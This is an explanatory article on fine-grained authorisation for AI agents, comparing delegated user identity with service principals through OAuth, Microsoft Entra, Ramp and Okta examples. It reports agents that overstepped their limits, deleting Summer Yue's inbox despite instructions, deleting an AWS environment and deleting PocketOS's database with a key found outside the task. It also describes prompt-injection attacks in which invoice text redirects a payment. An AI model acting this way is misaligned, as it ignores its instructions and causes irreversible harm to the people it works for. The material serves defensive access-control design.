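# Fine-grained authorisation for AI agents that act as a person or as a service principal

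## The two identities an AI agent can act under

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan work and then carries out the steps itself by calling other software. When a company lets an agent into its accounting, email or customer systems, those systems have to check every request against somebody's permissions. Fine-grained authorisation sets those permissions for a single task, whereas most companies today set them for a job role or a whole application.

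Suppose Maria, an accounts-payable clerk, asks an agent to pay a supplier invoice of 4,200 euros. The agent opens the invoice, finds the bank account in the supplier's record, and creates the payment. It could act with Maria's permissions, since she asked for the payment, with its own, since it makes the requests, or with a smaller set that covers only this payment. Identity products mostly offer the first two options, and how to produce the smaller set is still the subject of research and standards work.

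### Principals, roles, scopes and tokens

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that requester may carry it out. Maria's password and phone prompt authenticate her in the morning, but the payroll system may still deny her access because she isn't authorised to use it. An authenticated agent can still have far more authority than its task requires.

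A principal is any person or program that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Maria is one, and the agent can be another. Companies usually bundle permissions into roles, which are named sets of permissions attached to a job. Maria's role as an accounts-payable clerk, for example, might let her open any invoice, read any supplier record and create payments. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, an administrator assigns a role by specifying a principal, a role definition and the range of resources it covers, according to Microsoft's guidance on agent access.

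Programs usually carry their permissions in an access token, a short digital credential that they present with each request. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, defines it as a string denoting "a specific scope, lifetime, and other access attributes". A scope is a label for a broad kind of allowed action, such as "read mail" or, at Maria's company, "create payments". (Azure uses the same word for the range of resources in a role assignment, which causes some confusion.)

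Least privilege means that a principal should hold only the permissions its work needs. The idea comes from traditional computer security, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 128 papers, applies it to agents as one of its design principles. It is difficult to apply because it depends on what counts as the principal's work. Maria pays invoices all day, so a general permission to create payments fits her work reasonably well, but the same permission is far too broad for the agent, whose work is to pay one invoice.

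### How OAuth gives a program access

OAuth 2.0 is a standard for issuing access tokens. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2012. Before OAuth, a person who wanted a program to use her account typically gave it her password. Hardt lists the problems with this. The program had to store the password. It got overly broad access, which she could not limit to part of her data or to a period of time. To cut off one program, she had to change the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any of them exposed everything the password protected.

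OAuth gives the program a credential of its own instead. The standard has four parties. Maria is the resource owner, the person who can grant access. The agent is the client program. The company's login service is the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and the payment system is the resource server, which holds the protected data and accepts tokens. A payment then goes like this:

1. The agent requests authorisation from Maria, preferably by way of the login service.
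2. Maria agrees, and the agent receives a grant, a credential that stands for her agreement.
3. The agent authenticates itself to the login service and presents the grant.
4. The login service checks both and issues an access token.
5. The agent sends its request to the payment system together with the token.
6. The payment system checks the token and, if it is valid, carries out the request.

In the usual form of this exchange Maria types her password only into the login service, so the agent never has it.

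In Hardt's example, a woman lets a printing service fetch her own photos from a photo-sharing site. Maria's invoices, however, belong to her employer. In business systems, an administrator therefore often consents on users' behalf. Microsoft lets administrators consent for every user in an organisation at once, and requires their consent for many high-privilege permissions. Step 2 may therefore have happened months ago for all the clerks together, before the invoice existed.

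OAuth 2.0 also has a "client credentials" grant, which doesn't involve a person. A program authenticates as itself and receives a token for resources it controls, or for access that somebody arranged with the authorisation server beforehand. The standard has therefore supported both of the agent's possible identities since 2012.

### A person's identity or the software's own

An agent has a digital-twin identity when it uses a particular person's identity, so that systems apply that person's permissions. A service principal is an identity that belongs to a piece of software and has its own permissions. Both have known weaknesses. A digital-twin identity gives the agent all the permissions the person has for their job, while a service principal has the same permissions regardless of who makes a request or why.

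The vocabulary is not settled. "Digital twin" usually means a simulation, such as a computer model of a jet engine that engineers update with readings from the real one. The analyst firm Celent uses "digital identity twin" for a model of agent ownership in banking and insurance, and argues that most financial institutions are likely to converge on it, according to a description of its report in Retail Banker International. Ownership differs somewhat from permissions, since a company can make Maria answerable for an agent without letting the agent use her access. Most technical documents refer to "delegated" access, or to a program acting "on behalf of" a user.

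An agent can use Maria's identity in two ways. In delegated access, it acts for her under a token issued for that purpose, which can carry the agent's identifier alongside hers. In impersonation, it uses her password or logged-in session, and the payment system cannot tell the agent from Maria. Impersonation is not rare. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that handing personal and work credentials to agents has quickly become common.

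Unlike impersonation, delegated access in Microsoft's system requires separate authorisation for the user and the program, so a request succeeds only if both may make it. If *M* is the set of things Maria may do and *S* the set the agent's scopes allow, the agent can do only what is in both, *M* ∩ *S*. It can never exceed Maria's permissions, and the company can restrict it much further by choosing narrow scopes.

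A service principal has no *M* to limit it. Microsoft illustrates the difference with the Files.Read.All permission. A program that holds it as a delegated permission can read only the files that the signed-in user can open, while a program that holds the permission of the same name in its own right can read every file in the organisation. The access an administrator grants by approving "read all files" for an agent therefore depends on the identity under which the agent runs.

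### Microsoft's three modes

Microsoft Entra ID, a sign-in and directory service, has features made for agents. Microsoft describes three modes in which an agent can operate: on behalf of a regular user, as a service principal created for the agent, and through a user account created for the agent. In each mode, the access token has a subject (the identity the token represents) and an actor (the program using the token). The modes compare as follows for Maria's payment.

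| Mode | Subject of the token | Actor | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a signed-in user | Maria | The agent | Maria's, within the scopes granted to the agent |
| As a service principal | The agent | The agent | The agent's own, assigned by an administrator |
| As a user account made for the agent | The agent's user account | The agent | That account's, within the scopes granted to the agent |

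Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes the steps in the signed-in mode. Maria signs in to an ordinary application, which obtains a token for her and passes it to the agent's "blueprint", a template that holds the credentials for all agents of one kind. The blueprint proves its identity to Entra and gets a second token, tied to the particular agent. The agent presents both tokens to Entra, which issues a token for the payment system only after checking that Maria's token is intended for this blueprint and that the agent belongs to the blueprint. The new token works only for the payment system, because Microsoft gives every access token one subject and one destination. If the invoice archive and the supplier register are separate systems, the agent typically needs a token for each.

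When the agent acts as a service principal, it needs no token from Maria. Microsoft calls an agent identity "a special service principal" and lets a company record a human sponsor for it. The sponsor is a person or group who is accountable for the agent and whom the company can contact after a security incident. Sponsorship does not give the agent any of the sponsor's permissions. Maria could sponsor an agent that is allowed to pay suppliers she has never dealt with.

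An agent may need its own user account because some systems accept only user accounts. Microsoft's example is an agent with its own mailbox. In Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol*, the blueprint obtains a token for the agent, which the agent uses to obtain a token for the account. No other agent can use that account. "Impersonation" is used more loosely here than above, since the final token still identifies the agent as the actor.

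This account looks like an employee's but belongs to no employee. The agent uses the account's own permissions, as a service principal would, and Maria's limits don't apply. Software that receives the token can easily miss this. In the token fields that Microsoft documents, the identity type is "user" both when the agent acts for Maria and when it acts through its own account, and a separate numeric code marks the account as an agent's. A payment system that checks only the identity type would treat the agent as a human clerk.

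Auth0, another login provider, makes the same division. An agent that signs in with its own credentials is the subject of the token. When the agent exchanges a user's token instead, the user remains the subject and the agent appears in a separate actor field.

Microsoft recommends delegated access for data that belongs to a user. For background jobs, it recommends the software's own identity with the smallest workable set of permissions. Maria is signed in and has just asked for something, so delegated access fits her request. A scheduled run that pays all due invoices at two in the morning has no signed-in person, so a service principal is the likelier fit. The choice is less clear when an agent works for a user in the background, because Microsoft also supports refresh tokens, long-lived credentials that let the agent keep obtaining access tokens for Maria after she has closed her laptop.

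### What fine-grained permission would mean for one invoice

Suppose Maria's company follows this advice. The agent receives delegated tokens with scopes for reading invoices, reading supplier records and creating payments. Until the tokens expire, it can open any invoice Maria can open and pay any supplier she can pay, and its permissions do not mention the 4,200 euros.

To close that gap the company would need a task grant, a permission limited to one task, with its resources, actions, amounts and expiry. For this request it would allow the agent to:

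- read this invoice and no other;
- read this supplier's record, without changing it;
- create one payment of 4,200 euros to the bank account in that record;
- do all of this today, after which the permission lapses.

A task grant could narrow either Maria's identity or a service principal's, so it does not determine which one the agent should use. Some designs also give the task its own identity. Kim and colleagues distinguish user-level, agent-level and task-level identity, where a task-level identity is short-lived and covers one task or session. They consider it an open question whether an action should count as the human's, the agent's or the task's, and find that the answer often varies by field.

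Somebody also has to write the grant before the work begins, but the agent chooses its steps as it goes. If the invoice does not match the order, the agent may need to read the purchase order, which is not on the list above. Adding every purchase order in advance would restore the broad access the grant was meant to remove.

In February 2026, when AI agents were already in wide use, NIST put basic questions about this problem to the public. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a possible demonstration project, asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". It also asked how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, and whether the data that make up an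 agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

More than 600 formal responses came in, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on 10 November. In their August post, Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST want agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. The record for Maria's invoice would then name both her and the agent. That would not settle how much the agent may do, and in the same post they treat broad, role-based permissions as a continuing problem that agents will make worse. In November the demonstration project was still at the planning stage.

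## When the agent acts as the employee

Letting an agent use an employee's identity takes almost no preparation. Maria already has an account, the payment system already has her permissions, and nobody has to decide what the agent should be allowed to do. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 31% of whom said that agents in their organisation operate under a human user's identity. Respondents could give several answers, and more named application identities (52%) or shared service accounts (43%). The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran the survey. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions, so the figures are best treated as a rough guide.

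The access an agent borrows from Maria can range from broad, when it has her password, to narrow, when it has a token that the login service issued to one program for one system.

### Passwords and open sessions

The loosest method is for the agent to impersonate Maria, using her password or a browser where she has already signed in. The agent clicks and types on the same pages she uses. Programs normally make requests through interfaces called APIs, where companies place controls. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, points out that agents working through web pages bypass those controls. The agent has no token of its own, so it has no scopes.

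In NIST's August 2026 post, Fisher and Galluzzo object to credential sharing mainly because it destroys accountability. They single out financial transactions and health records, where an organisation may later have to prove who did what. If the agent uses Maria's password and pays the wrong account, neither she nor her employer can prove which of them, Maria or the agent, made the payment.

Fisher and Galluzzo consider the problem easier inside companies, which can register their agents and issue credentials to them using existing standards. A bank or shop has little control over the agents its customers bring, and people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. Agents can also ask for passwords. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets them request input from the user during a task. Fisher and Galluzzo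 warn that this feature could be used to collect credentials, and the protocol advises against using it for sensitive information.

### The person's account on her own computer

An agent can also run as a program on Maria's laptop. The operating system treats it like any other program she starts, so it can open her files, run commands with her rights and use her saved sign-ins. Fisher and Galluzzo say this arrangement is common for writing software and preparing documents, and that many developers prefer it. They object that the agent both impersonates the user and has broad access, while the company has no central record of which agents exist. They suggest running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and commands an agent can use. A sandbox protects the laptop, but it does much less for the payment system if the agent still has a working session there.

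Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had an incident of this kind in February 2026. She had connected agents built with the program OpenClaw to her email, after the workflow had run in a test inbox for weeks, according to Goldman (2026). In her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages although she had told it to ask first, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman reports that it deleted the entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Both accounts rely on Yue's own report. She said the agent lost her instruction during "context compaction", when it condensed the earlier conversation to make room for more.

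The mail system accepted the deletions because Yue has permission to delete her own mail. She had told the agent to ask first, but that instruction existed only in the conversation, so nothing enforced it once the agent lost it.

### The on-behalf-of flow

The on-behalf-of flow is the usual way to get a delegated token. A program that has received a person's token exchanges it for a new one, which lets it call a further system in that person's name. The process for agents in Microsoft's system, set out in Microsoft's *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents*, would go like this for Maria:

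1. Maria or an administrator approves the permissions that the agent may use on her behalf. Entra records the approval but issues no token yet.
2. Maria signs in to the application in which she talks to the agent. The application passes her token to the agent's service, which validates it and reads her identity from it.
3. The agent exchanges her token and its blueprint's for one that works in the payment system, as described earlier, and names the scopes it wants there.
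4. The agent attaches the new token to its request, and the payment system applies Maria's permissions.

According to Microsoft's list of token fields, the token that reaches the payment system contains Maria's user ID, the agent's application ID, the approved scopes and a code marking the actor as an agent. Microsoft explains in its description of the general protocol that her roles stay with her and never pass to the agent. A payment system that reads all these fields can apply her limits and record that an agent made the request.

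None of the fields contains the invoice number, the amount or what Maria asked for. The scopes may also be broad. Microsoft's sample code requests a scope called ".default", which stands for all the permissions already approved for the program. To handle one invoice, an agent built this way would get a token that covers everything it might do for her in that system.

| How the agent holds Maria's identity | What the payment system sees | What the agent can reach | How the company can cut it off |
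|---|---|---|---|
| Her password or open session | Maria | Everything she can reach with that password or session | Change the password or end the session, which also interrupts her |
| Her account on her laptop | Maria, where the agent uses her saved sign-ins | Her files, programs and stored credentials | Stop the program and replace any credentials it could read |
| A delegated token | Maria as the user, the agent as the actor | Whatever both her permissions and the scopes allow, in one system | Withdraw the approval and let issued tokens expire |

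### What the company gains

With a delegated token, the company's existing permissions apply from the first request. In an example from Microsoft, an agent that schedules one user's meetings can't access anyone else's calendar. Row-level rules, which determine the individual records a person can see, also keep working. If Maria may see only one subsidiary's invoices, the accounting system applies that restriction to the user named in the token, so nobody has to write it again for the agent. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output, because an agent with wider access could put another department's figures into an answer to Maria. Delegated access does this without extra work when Maria is the only reader.

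Sign-in rules also apply. If the payment system requires a fresh confirmation on Maria's phone, Entra refuses the exchange until the application prompts her and she confirms.

Ramp's guide to agent access, *Identity*, says that an agent in Ramp, which companies use to manage cards and pay bills, runs as the user who connected it and sees the same businesses, cards, funds and workflows. Ramp attributes the agent's actions to that user, and an example in the guide labels a transaction as made by Claude on behalf of an employee named Dana. Connecting an agent requires a separate permission, which Ramp's standard accounting and employee roles include for a user's own connections. If a change of role removes that permission, the user's connections stop working immediately. Otherwise, they expire after 30 days.

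The user also chooses between "Full access" and "Read-only" when she connects the agent. Read-only would be enough if Maria wanted a list of unpaid invoices. To pay one invoice, she would have to choose full access, and the agent would keep it for up to 30 days unless someone ended the connection earlier. A user's AI tools can share one connection, so an administrator who revokes it cuts off every tool that uses it.

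### Permissions that relied on a person

Maria's permissions cover her whole job, most of which has nothing to do with this invoice. In the survey, 74% of respondents agreed, most of them only "somewhat", that agents often receive more access than their tasks need. About half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a human or another system. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they are what one would expect when a company reuses an account it set up for a person.

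Excess permissions often do little harm when a person holds them. Maria could pay the same invoice twice, or pay a supplier whose bank details changed an hour ago, but she would probably stop and ask somebody. The payment system may not check for either, because the company relied on her to notice. Microsoft similarly says that many powerful functions in its own directory "assume a human administrator with careful intent", so it blocks agents from receiving certain permissions, such as full control over all user accounts, even if an administrator consents. Those blocks protect only the directory, so a company has to add its own to its payment system.

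In December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (Financial Times, February 2026). Four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also hadn't required a second person's approval, though they normally would.

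Amazon disputed the report and blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool, or with manual work. The event affected one service, which customers use to analyse their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

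The two accounts agree that the agent worked with an engineer's rights, and that those rights were wider than Amazon had intended. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

The disagreement is about whether the agent made any difference. Amazon is right that the same role would have let an engineer delete the environment by hand. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it has published no comparison with how often engineers with the same excess permission would have chosen deletion. Amazon's explanation of later outages has also been contested. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that this reference had disappeared before a meeting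 about them. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. Fortune's account doesn't establish whose permissions the tools were using.

Speed changes what a permission is worth, even when the agent is no more error-prone than a person. Suppose the payment system caps each payment at *L* euros, the user makes *r* payments an hour, and nobody notices a fault for *t* hours. The most that can go wrong is

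*L* × *r* × *t*.

If each payment is capped at 10,000 euros, and Maria makes ten an hour for two hours before anyone notices, she could misdirect at most 200,000 euros. An agent making one payment a second under the same cap could misdirect 72 million in that time, though the account would probably run out first. These figures are invented, but they show that a cap on each payment usefully limits losses only when payments are made at a clerk's pace. South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, since an expiry time does little to contain an agent this fast.

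Fisher and Galluzzo add that agents can try many routes to a goal and may use unexpected tools or data. They warn that even under strict limits, an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain further access. A laptop account makes this easier, because developers often leave such credentials in local files.

### The confused deputy

Someone else can also get an agent to misuse Maria's rights. This problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

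Users could tell the compiler where to write its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file, which he had no permission to change himself. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the company's billing information.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had both the user's authority and its own, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Checking for the name of the billing file wouldn't have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. He preferred to replace file names with "capabilities", references that both identify a file and permit its use. The user could then have given the compiler capabilities only for files the user was allowed to write to.

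A program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority in this way is called a confused deputy. Maria's agent can become one while reading the invoice, because the supplier, or someone posing as the supplier, wrote its text, and a language model may treat part of it as an instruction. If the agent then sends the 4,200 euros to a different bank account, the payment system receives a valid token for a user who is allowed to make payments, so every check on Maria's identity and permissions succeeds.

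Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe this as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They argue that authorisation should take into account both who passed authority to whom and where the content behind an action came from. Maria's token covers part of the chain of authority but has no information about the content's origin, so the payment system can't detect that the new account number came from an attachment.

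In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that better models will eliminate prompt injection. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection, in which hostile input runs as a database command, because a database can keep commands and data apart. But a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, which makes it "inherently confusable". Training and filtering can make attacks less frequent, but he recommends relying more on ordinary software that limits what the system can do.

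He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This works well for email from strangers, who have no business using a company's internal tools. It's more awkward for invoices, because a supplier has no right to make payments from the company's account. An agent that followed the rule strictly could no longer pay an invoice after opening it. The company would have to take the payment decision away from the model that reads the invoice, or set the amount and bank account beforehand.

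The way the agent holds Maria's identity affects how far such an attack can go. In the survey, 81% of respondents agreed that manipulated prompts could make an agent reveal credentials. A stolen password works until somebody changes it, possibly in several systems, whereas a delegated token works in one system and soon expires. The sample token in Microsoft's documentation lasts 3,269 seconds, about 54 minutes. But a valid token does not prevent a fraudulent payment that falls within Maria's own permissions.

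### Work that continues without the person

Suppose Maria tells the agent on Friday to pay the invoice once the goods arrive, and they arrive on Tuesday, when she's on holiday. Her access token expired on Friday, but if the application asked for offline access, the agent can use a refresh token to get a new one, and the payment will still appear under her name. Maria agreed to one payment, but the refresh token lets the agent use every approved scope for as long as the token is valid.

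If the company requires a fresh confirmation on her phone, the exchange fails and the payment is delayed. Neither outcome is very satisfactory. South recommends sending the approval request to the user's device so the agent can do other work until she answers, but this still requires a person to respond.

Changes in Maria's job cause similar trouble. If she becomes a manager, the agent gains a manager's permissions even though its task hasn't changed. If she leaves and the company closes her account, the agent loses access, which is good for security but may stop work the company still needs. To avoid this, the company might be tempted to leave her account open. South advises against tying an agent's management to a single user and wants companies to have a procedure for transferring ownership.

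Ramp says its role changes take effect immediately, but in other systems an agent may keep its old access until its token expires. South finds no widely used protocol for combining the different permissions of several people who instruct the same agent in a group chat.

### When a delegated token may be enough

Borrowed identity still suits some tasks. South considers existing OAuth methods effective when a user is present and the agent works with several tools inside one company. In South's example, an employee's assistant looks up a customer, updates a project list and searches an internal knowledge base. All the tools share one login service, and administrators can set the scopes centrally.

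Suppose Maria asks which of a supplier's invoices are overdue. A delegated token with read-only scopes lets the agent see only what she could look up herself. She reads the answer straight away and can check it against the accounting system, so she would probably lose only a few minutes to a mistake. Building a separate grant for each such question would take effort and prevent little harm. Practitioners don't seem to put per-task access first. Asked what would most help them expand their use of agents safely, 32% of respondents in the survey chose short-lived access for each task, compared with 52% for real-time visibility of agents' actions and 45% for a clear separation between agents and humans.

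Reading is low-risk only under certain conditions. An agent that can read Maria's mailbox and also send messages could pass confidential material to an outsider after reading a hostile email. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat both reads and writes as actions that need authorisation. A delegated token is easiest to defend when the records aren't especially sensitive, the agent can't send them elsewhere, and the person is there to see the result. Paying the invoice doesn't meet these conditions even with Maria at her desk, because she may notice a wrong account number only after the money has gone.

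## When the agent has an identity of its own

The company can give the agent its own account instead of lending it Maria's. The agent then works as a service principal. An administrator assigns its permissions, which stay the same when Maria goes on holiday or changes jobs. This makes it much clearer who made a payment. It also removes the main limit on borrowed access, because the agent's permissions no longer depend on Maria's.

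### Signing in without a person

OAuth's client-credentials flow would work like this for the company's nightly payment run:

1. In advance, an administrator grants the agent permission to read invoices, read supplier records and create payments.
2. At two in the morning a timer starts the agent, which proves its identity to the login service with a credential such as a certificate.
3. The login service looks up what the administrator granted and issues an access token for the payment system.
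4. The agent sends the token with each request, and the payment system checks that it is valid and includes permission to create payments.

When the agent acts under its own identity, no clerk takes part, so the token contains no clerk's name. In Entra, Microsoft requires an administrator to approve the permissions an agent uses this way. The agent can send the administrator a link to the consent page, for instance in a chat message. The administrator approves a set of named permissions there, usually long before anyone knows which invoices will come in. Microsoft's sample request then uses the scope ".default", as in the delegated flow, so each token contains every permission the administrator has approved for the system the agent is calling.

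### Why this suits unattended work

This flow can handle both the nightly run and Maria's Friday request, where the goods arrived while she was away. The agent doesn't need her refresh token or a confirmation on her phone, and the payment appears under the agent's name. If Maria leaves the company, it can close her account the same day without stopping the agent.

The agent can also have fewer permissions than any clerk. An agent that only compares invoices with purchase orders needs just read access to both, whereas a clerk's account would also let it pay invoices.

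Companies have long run ordinary software this way, often with broad permissions. That was tolerable because a conventional program does only what its code specifies. A script that pays approved invoices may have permission to pay any supplier, but it has no instructions for paying an unapproved invoice. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026), a blog post from a large login provider, makes the same argument. An agent chooses its requests as it works, and the text of an invoice can influence the choice. Fixed code therefore no longer limits how a broad permission is used.

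### One agent for 200 clerks

Suppose the company now lets all 200 of its accounts-payable clerks give work to this agent. Let *N*₁ be the permissions that the first clerk's tasks require, *N*₂ the second clerk's, and so on. The agent's own permissions, *S*, have to cover all of them:

*S* ⊇ *N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*₂₀₀.

Maria's permissions, *M*, don't appear in this formula, so she can get the agent to do anything in *S* that isn't in *M*, even though she can't do it herself.

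If the company has 20 subsidiaries with ten clerks each, and each clerk may see only her own subsidiary's invoices, an agent that serves them all has to see the invoices of all 20. Maria may innocently ask which suppliers the company is late in paying, and the agent will answer with figures from 19 subsidiaries whose books she has no right to read. The agent can also combine powers that the company may have kept apart on purpose. If some clerks may update suppliers' bank details and others may make payments, an agent that serves both groups can do both.

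Like Hardy's compiler, the agent has authority its users lack and uses it on their behalf. A hostile invoice is also more dangerous with a shared agent, because it can exploit every permission the 200 clerks might need. If the agent were using Maria's delegated token, the invoice could exploit only hers.

The company could have the agent check who is asking. An instruction in the agent's prompt would be a weak check, for the same reason that Yue's instruction to ask first didn't protect her inbox. A check in ordinary code would be more reliable, but developers would have to copy the accounting system's rules about who may see what into the agent's software and keep the copy current. That is manageable for one rule about subsidiaries but gets harder with every exception.

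Splitting the agent also helps. Microsoft gives the example of a sales assistant that a company deploys separately for North America, South America and other teams, each copy with its own identity. Maria's company could do the same with 20 invoice agents, each with access to only one subsidiary. Every clerk would still have access through her agent to whatever her nine colleagues' tasks require.

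### Okta's salary test

Okta published a demonstration of this problem on 24 June 2026. It set up an MCP server, which offers tools to agents, for employees' pay. The server had separate scopes for reading one's own salary, reading every salary and changing anyone's salary. Okta then ran the same compensation assistant first as a "service app", its term for a program with its own credentials, and then with an agent identity in Okta's directory. The second set-up used Cross-App Access, which checks the user's permissions as well as the agent's.

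Three fictional employees made progressively broader requests. Requests within a person's own permissions succeeded under both set-ups. The results of the other requests, and of Bob's request for everything, were as follows.

| Employee | Already permitted to | Agent requests permission to | Service app | Agent identity with Cross-App Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, an engineer | Read his own salary | Read every salary | Granted | Refused |
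| Charlie | Read his own salary | Read and change every salary | Granted | Refused |
| Alice, who plans compensation | Read every salary | Change salaries | Granted | Refused |
| Bob, in the finance chief's office | Read and change every salary | Read and change every salary | Granted | Granted |

Okta says this gave an ordinary employee access to the whole salary ledger. Its evidence is the decoded tokens, which include the scope for reading every salary, but it doesn't show any salary data that the agent retrieved with them. This evidence establishes that the login service would issue such a token if an agent asked for too much access. Okta didn't measure how often an agent would ask.

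The service app exchanged Charlie's token for a new one, much as in the on-behalf-of flow, instead of using the client-credentials flow. The new token still had Charlie as its subject. In Microsoft's version of the on-behalf-of flow, the receiving system applies the user's permissions. In Okta's test, the scope itself represented the right to read every salary, and the login service issued that scope after checking only what the service app was allowed to do. A salary server that looked up Charlie's group could still have refused him. So putting the employee's name in a token doesn't protect anything unless some system checks what that employee may do.

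Okta has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the agent identities that did well in the test and co-wrote the method they used. Also, the service app could read every salary only because someone had granted it that scope. Okta would presumably reply, rightly, that an agent working for Alice and Bob as well as Charlie needs that scope.

### Keys that work for anyone

A service principal needs a credential to prove its identity. The simplest is a client secret, a long string that works like a password. A program can read the secret from a file and use it for months without anyone present, but so can anyone else who finds the file, including another agent. Microsoft advises against using client secrets for agents in production. It recommends certificates or, preferably, managed identities. With a managed identity, Azure confirms the identity of software running on its own machines,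 so nobody has to store a key.

An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, showed how much damage an agent can do with a stored key. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that the company's customers were using. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. By his account, it searched for a key, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

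Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of. Railway later recovered all the data.

Okta cites the incident, alongside its salary test, as another case of an agent with more privilege than its work required. However, the key belonged to a person rather than a service principal. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it was a long-lived API token, stored on the user's machine and "account scoped", the broadest of Railway's levels of access. The agent therefore had access to the person's whole Railway account. Crane says he had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes.

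Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have used a narrower token. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that each was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab says the right scope existed, though he concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single environment within a project, so Crane appears to be wrong about environments. But none of these token types restricts the agent to one kind of action, such as managing domains, so if Crane had needed to manage domains in the production environment, a token for that environment might still have let the agent delete the database.

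The agent was also working under written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked it why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, so it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. The deletion request went through because it carried a valid token, and Railway's API treated it like a request from any deployment script. Railway has since changed the API so that deletions can be undone for 48 hours, which limits the damage from a stray key, whoever uses it.

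### How Microsoft separates the key from the permissions

Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft says is now generally available, separates the credential from the permissions, whereas an ordinary service principal has both. The blueprint has the credential, and each agent identity has permissions. An agent may also have a user account.

| Object | What it stands for | How it authenticates | What it can receive |
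|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | A kind of agent, such as "invoice agent" | With a managed identity, a certificate or a secret | Permissions for its agents to inherit |
| Agent identity | One particular agent | With a token that the blueprint obtains for it | Its own roles and permissions, plus the inherited ones |
| Agent's user account (optional) | The same agent, where a system accepts only users | With a token issued to its agent identity | Group memberships, software licences, a mailbox |

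For the nightly run, Entra issues tokens in much the same sequence as for a signed-in user, but without a token from Maria. The final token carries the agent's own permissions, so two agents made from the same blueprint can have different access.

Microsoft recommends one blueprint per "trust boundary", meaning a group of agents that share a machine environment, files and secrets, and that a single break-in would probably expose together. It also recommends a separate identity for each agent with a distinct job, but not for extra copies of the same agent. By that rule, Maria's company would need only one identity for the invoice agent, even if 50 copies ran at month-end.

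Inheritance saves work but can spread permissions further than anyone intended. An administrator can list the permissions that agents may inherit, or let them inherit all permissions for a given system. Microsoft explains that with the second setting, agents automatically inherit anything the administrator later grants to their blueprint. It advises starting with a short list.

#### Why Microsoft advises against ordinary service principals

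Microsoft built ordinary service principals for scripts that do the same thing every time, and it now recommends against using them for agents. They don't require a sponsor, and they lack agent-specific log entries and the blocks that stop agents from receiving certain high-level privileges. Microsoft says that earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, two of its products for building agents, used ordinary service principals, and that agents created that way don't get the new behaviour.

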